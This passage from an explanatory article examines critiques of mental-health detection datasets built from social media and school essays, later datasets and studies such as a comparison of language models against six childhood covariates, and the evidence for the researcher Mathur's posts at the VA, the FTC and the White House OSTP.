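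Mathur and colleagues want researchers to practice reflexivity, which means examining how their own position affects their work. A team would ask who might be at risk from a project and whose knowledge of illness counts in it. They also want social scientists involved from the start, and doubt that inviting patients to help design a system will always be enough to fix it. In some cases, they write, the only way forward may be to resist a system or not build it. They give no test for recognizing such cases, which makes this the least usable part of their advice.

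### The case for automated detection

Lynn and colleagues argue the other side, pointing out that mental health services are overworked, that suicide rates had been rising among US veterans and young people, and that analyzing language is quick and easy to do on a large scale. Other researchers add that patients do not always tell their clinicians about suicidal thoughts.

Mathur and colleagues accept that there is a shortage, but reply that a risk score does not create psychiatrists, affordable treatment or trust. This is true, but when there are too few psychiatrists, somebody still has to decide who sees one first, and the paper contains no evidence that using a model would lead to worse choices than clinics make now. However, according to the notes for one contest, false alarms "or even true positives" might produce more cases than services could handle. Whether detection helps depends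 on what happens after the warning, which neither the contests nor the 2022 study measured.

Monitoring people secretly is harder to defend. To protect privacy, the contest organizers removed names, required ethics approval and, for the Reddit data, set up a committee with the American Association of Suicidology to review requests for access. Some researchers in the field also recommend that monitoring be opt-in. Yet Mathur and colleagues found that much of the interest in implicit signals came from the prospect of assessing people without their knowledge, and of alerting a clinician without necessarily alerting the patient. This is much better evidence that such monitoring should be disclosed than Mathur had offered in his 2019 testimony.

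The study has clear limits, some of which its authors acknowledge. They examined one community and three datasets, all open to academics, because companies do not share their data and privacy law protects hospital records. They did not aim to review the field systematically. They also did not train or test a model, so they can show how an error might arise but not how large it is or whom it affects. Because they worked from documents, recordings and the datasets, patients appear in the paper mainly through what the patients had written for other readers.

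### Datasets since 2022

Later work suggests that the three datasets were fairly typical. *A Survey on Mental Health Datasets and Resources*, by Gong, Dai and colleagues, covers 229 datasets from 2001 to 2025. Of the 37 on PTSD, 35 rely mainly on social media text, and many followed the pattern set by the 2015 Twitter contest. Gong and colleagues also warn that self-reported diagnoses leave doubt about who is ill. One of them, Philip Resnik, helped create both the Reddit dataset and the 2018 essay contest, so people inside the field now make some of the same criticisms.

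Many new projects nevertheless repeat the practices that Mathur and colleagues described. *RSD-15K* (2025) is a larger social media dataset labelled for suicide risk, and its makers discuss ethics largely as a question of privacy. *MindSET* (2025) offers more social media data, "rigorously cleaned", as a new benchmark. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) combines four existing Reddit datasets into one benchmark. Larger, cleaner datasets can reduce random errors, but they still leave out people who never post. *MentalBench* (2026) tests how well language models diagnose according to the DSM, the American psychiatric manual. Mathur and colleagues thought machine learning researchers had adopted the manual uncritically.

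*Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (2026), a review, found few clinical datasets, because the material is so sensitive, and none in languages with few digital resources. Some datasets take their labels from formal diagnostic criteria and others from self-report questionnaires. The review proposes using language models to help apply the formal criteria consistently, even where clinicians can do little of the work. That might make the labels more uniform, but it would also give the people described less say in how their words are interpreted.

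The 2015 CLPsych contest attached one permanent label to each user. In 2026, teams had to track changes in a person's mental health across a series of posts, which is closer to how people experience illness. The paper probably did not cause this shift, since the organizers had already begun to study "moments of change" in 2022. The new task is difficult. *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026* (2026) lists winning scores of 0.44 and 0.60 on two of the classification tasks, where 1 would be perfect. In *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (2026), one of the winning teams reports that it kept the posts on protected servers and ran its language models locally.

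Others have taken up the broader argument about whose account of illness counts. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) calls the problem "sociotechnical" and recommends that people with mental illness help define what would work for them. The sociologist Mira Vale (2026), in *Building the Moral Infrastructure of Mental Health AI*, reports that researchers in digital psychiatry often trust data from phones and sensors more than patients' own accounts. One psychologist told her that "people are very unreliable". Vale says researchers present this as a technical choice, but she considers it a moral one because it settles who has authority over a patient's distress.

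*No Transformer Beats Six Covariates* (Kua, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the criticism, which Mathur and his co-authors could not test themselves. It uses the same school essays but does not cite their paper. Kua, Hasan and colleagues tried to predict which of 7,226 people would report probable depressive symptoms at 23, and 497 did. They scored each model by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen person with symptoms a higher score than a randomly chosen person without, so guessing scores 0.5.

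Seven language models trained on the essays reached at most 0.670 in the main comparison. A simple formula with six facts from childhood reached 0.737, and adding a text model's score to it made no detectable difference. Four general-purpose language models not trained on the essays did worst, at 0.54 to 0.57. These four were fairly small because the data license forbids sending the essays to outside services, so their scores do not show what the strongest current models could do.

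Old-fashioned vocabulary was probably not the reason, because two of the trained models could tell a child's sex from the essay almost perfectly and were good at recognizing low scores on ability tests. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, likewise found that models could judge cognitive ability from these essays about as well as teachers. Kua and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which people rated the essays for optimism and other qualities, and the ratings were related to later depression.

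These results partly support the worry about proxies. When Kua and colleagues split each trained model's score into a part explained by the six facts and a remainder, the remainder predicted depression hardly better than chance. The models' predictive power came mostly from information already in the six facts, one of which was the father's social class. But the formula that beat them uses class directly, along with two behavior ratings from the same teachers' checklist that Mathur and colleagues distrusted. Giving up text would therefore not remove the possible bias against poor children.

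The formula is not ready for use either. Fewer than two in ten people it flagged had symptoms at 23, and it worked less well for women than for men. Kua and colleagues warn that others could run their program on children's writing today, for surveillance or to decide, without involving a clinician, who gets care.

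## Federal posts and the White House role

Mathur joined the US government the same year he published the dataset study. On February 28, 2022, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the federal government's purchasing and buildings, announced him as one of 25 new Presidential Innovation Fellows. It listed his placement as the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans (GSA, 2022). People also often describe him as a former AI adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), but the evidence for that post is much weaker.

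### How the fellowship works

OSTP started the fellowship program in 2012, under President Obama, and GSA has run it since 2013. GSA hires a class of fellows each year and lends most of them to other agencies as in-house advisers, so fellows usually don't work at the White House despite their presidential title.

A fellow's first term lasts a year. According to FCW's *GSA announces 2022 Presidential Innovation Fellows class* (2022), the agency and the fellow can agree to extend it, and fellows can stay in government afterwards. GSA reports that many stay. By February 2022 the program had recruited more than 200 people, who had worked in more than 40 agencies.

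Fellows do very different kinds of work. In *Passion and Purpose*, Di Frances, the program's executive director, introduced the 2021 class of 34 fellows at 22 agencies. Of their 26 projects, 12 focused on AI. One fellow went to the Department of Labor to develop protocols against unintended bias in hiring software that assesses people with disabilities. Another became GSA's chief data officer. Di Frances described what each fellow would do, but GSA's announcement of Mathur's class listed only names and agencies, so his original project is unknown.

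Ha-Hoa Hamano, a fellow in the same class who went to NASA, said that she had spent much of her career pressing for change from outside and wanted to work within an institution that has to serve the public on a large scale. Mathur had similarly gone from campaigning for drug access and criticizing hospital software to working at a federal agency, but he appears not to have publicly explained his reasons.

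### Machine learning operations at Veterans Affairs

The AI Now Institute's biography gives Mathur's title at the VA as "Senior Advisor on MLOps". GSA's list independently confirms the agency but not the title. The Presidential Innovation Fellows directory describes him as an expert in building technology for health systems and lists his skills as data science and analytics, product, and software and cloud infrastructure. These skills would suit an MLOps role, though the directory doesn't mention one.

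MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the work of deploying, monitoring and updating machine learning models. A model can become less accurate without changing, because its accuracy depends on new data resembling its training data. In a hospital, the patients, treatments and equipment all change. When accuracy falls, the software usually keeps making predictions without producing an error message.

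An MLOps team therefore records the data and code behind each version of a model and tests new versions before releasing them. Once the model is running, the team compares incoming data with the training data and checks predictions against what later happened to the patients. It also keeps the previous version available in case the new one fails.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn nurses when a patient may be getting worse, and blood sugar is one of its inputs. The model was trained on readings in milligrams per deciliter, where 100 is an ordinary value. The laboratory then switches to millimoles per liter, so the same reading arrives as about 5.6. Nearly every patient's blood sugar would now register as dangerously low, and nurses would get many false warnings. An automatic comparison with the training dataset would reveal the sudden drop, and the engineers could then convert the units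 and test the model again. They would not need to retrain it, because the patients had not changed.

If doctors had started treating patients differently, converting units would not help. The same blood sugar reading might then mean a different level of risk, and the team would have to retrain the model on newer records. The changing HIV treatment rules in Mathur's 2020 paper are a real example.

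Monitoring is less useful against a mistake that was there from the start, such as using cost as a proxy in the algorithm that Mathur cited in 2019. He had called for oversight of hospital algorithms that included a review before a hospital commits to a system, while most MLOps work happens after that decision.

It is unclear whether Mathur applied these ideas at the VA, because no public document appears to describe his duties or name a system he advised on. The title "Advisor" suggests that he gave guidance to the department's staff, but he may also have built software, as some fellows do.

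### The Federal Trade Commission

The same biography lists Mathur as an "Advisor on AI" at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law. The biography is apparently the only public source for this post. The claim is credible because AI Now knew Mathur well and was right about his VA role, but the institute may have used text he supplied.

The FTC was not one of the 14 agencies that received fellows from the 2022 class, so this was not his original placement, and he must have taken on the work separately or under a later arrangement. That would not have been unusual, because two fellows from the 2021 class, Raashee Gupta Erry and Vivian Lee, had already gone to the FTC to study digital advertising markets.

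The biography lists both posts as current, which implies that Mathur held them at the same time. It doesn't cover how he divided his time, when he began at the FTC or what he advised on, so there is no basis for linking him to any particular FTC investigation or policy on AI.

The biography is also hard to date. It must be from after Mathur became a fellow in 2022, and the newest publication listed on the page is the dataset study, dated November 11, 2022. If AI Now wrote the biography around then, Mathur was still in the first year of his fellowship. But the institute could have added the study without revising the biography, or left the page unchanged for years afterwards.

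### The evidence for a post at OSTP

There appears to be no primary source that places Mathur at OSTP or gives a title, dates or duties for a job there. Neither his official Presidential Innovation Fellows biography nor his AI Now biography mentions OSTP, but both could predate such a job, so the omissions are only weak evidence that he didn't work there.

Congress created OSTP in 1976 to give the president scientific and technical advice. It belongs to the Executive Office of the President, the offices that directly support the president. It also coordinates policy and research among federal agencies and helps to resolve disputes between them, according to Blevins and Roan (2023) in *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, a report for Congress. An AI adviser there would presumably have worked on policy for many agencies, rather than advising one department on how to run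 its models.

The most useful evidence is an OSTP staff list from October 2, 2023, which does not include Mathur (OSTP, 2023). It names about 135 people, including interns and consultants. Three had artificial intelligence in their titles, two of them as leaders of the National AI Initiative Office. Two others, April Chen and Justin Cole, were Presidential Innovation Fellows. Because the list includes short-term staff, Mathur was probably not working at OSTP on that date, but he could have worked there earlier or later.

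OSTP published other lists, including one dated May 13, 2022, that E&E News used that month for an article about the office's climate staff. That list dates from less than three months after GSA announced Mathur's class, so even if it doesn't name him, he could have moved to OSTP later. A list from 2024 would be more informative.

Such a move was possible. Cole, from the 2021 class, started at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, and was a fellow at OSTP by October 2023. Olivia Zhu, from Mathur's own class, started at the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office. The OSTP list includes an "Oliva Zhu", almost certainly the same person, as a senior policy advisor rather than a fellow.

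However, few members of Mathur's class were at OSTP on the date of the October 2023 list. GSA had first placed 21 of the 25 outside the Executive Office of the President, and none of those 21 was on the list. This is little evidence about Mathur individually, because people could have worked at OSTP before or after that date, but it makes a fellowship at another agency weak evidence of a later job there.

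The office's staffing arrangements make short assignments harder to trace. Blevins and Roan report that OSTP has long used fellows, temporary appointees from outside government and employees lent by other agencies because its budget would not pay for enough staff. They list requesting data on these categories of staff as an option for Congress, which suggests that lawmakers did not routinely receive a breakdown. If the VA had lent Mathur to OSTP for a few months between two published lists, there might be little public record of it.

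The description could also have come from a misunderstanding. OSTP founded the fellowship, the title includes the word "Presidential", and GSA said the 2022 class's work would include "advising on critical technology efforts at the White House-level". GSA was describing the class as a whole, and it assigned three other fellows to the Executive Office of the President, but a reader could easily have applied the phrase to Mathur.

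A real post is perhaps the more likely explanation, because a careless reading of "Presidential Innovation Fellow" would not normally produce a phrase as specific as "former AI adviser at OSTP". But people copy biographical details from one another, so repetition adds little support, and the post remains unconfirmed. A dated staff list or an event program that gave his title could settle whether he held it, though his duties would need a fuller source.

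### His present role

Mathur's present role is also unclear, since no public source from 2025 or 2026 appears to give it. AI Now still writes in its biography of him that he "currently serves" at the VA and the FTC, but the page is undated. Without an extension, his fellowship would have ended in early 2023. Some fellows stay longer, as April Chen did, and Mathur could also have left the program for another government job.

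Mathur's last securely dated role is the fellowship at the VA, which GSA announced on February 28, 2022. The fellowship program was still running in April 2026, when GSA announced 17 new fellows at ten agencies, including the VA and the Executive Office of the President, but that announcement does not show whether members of the 2022 class are still in government.
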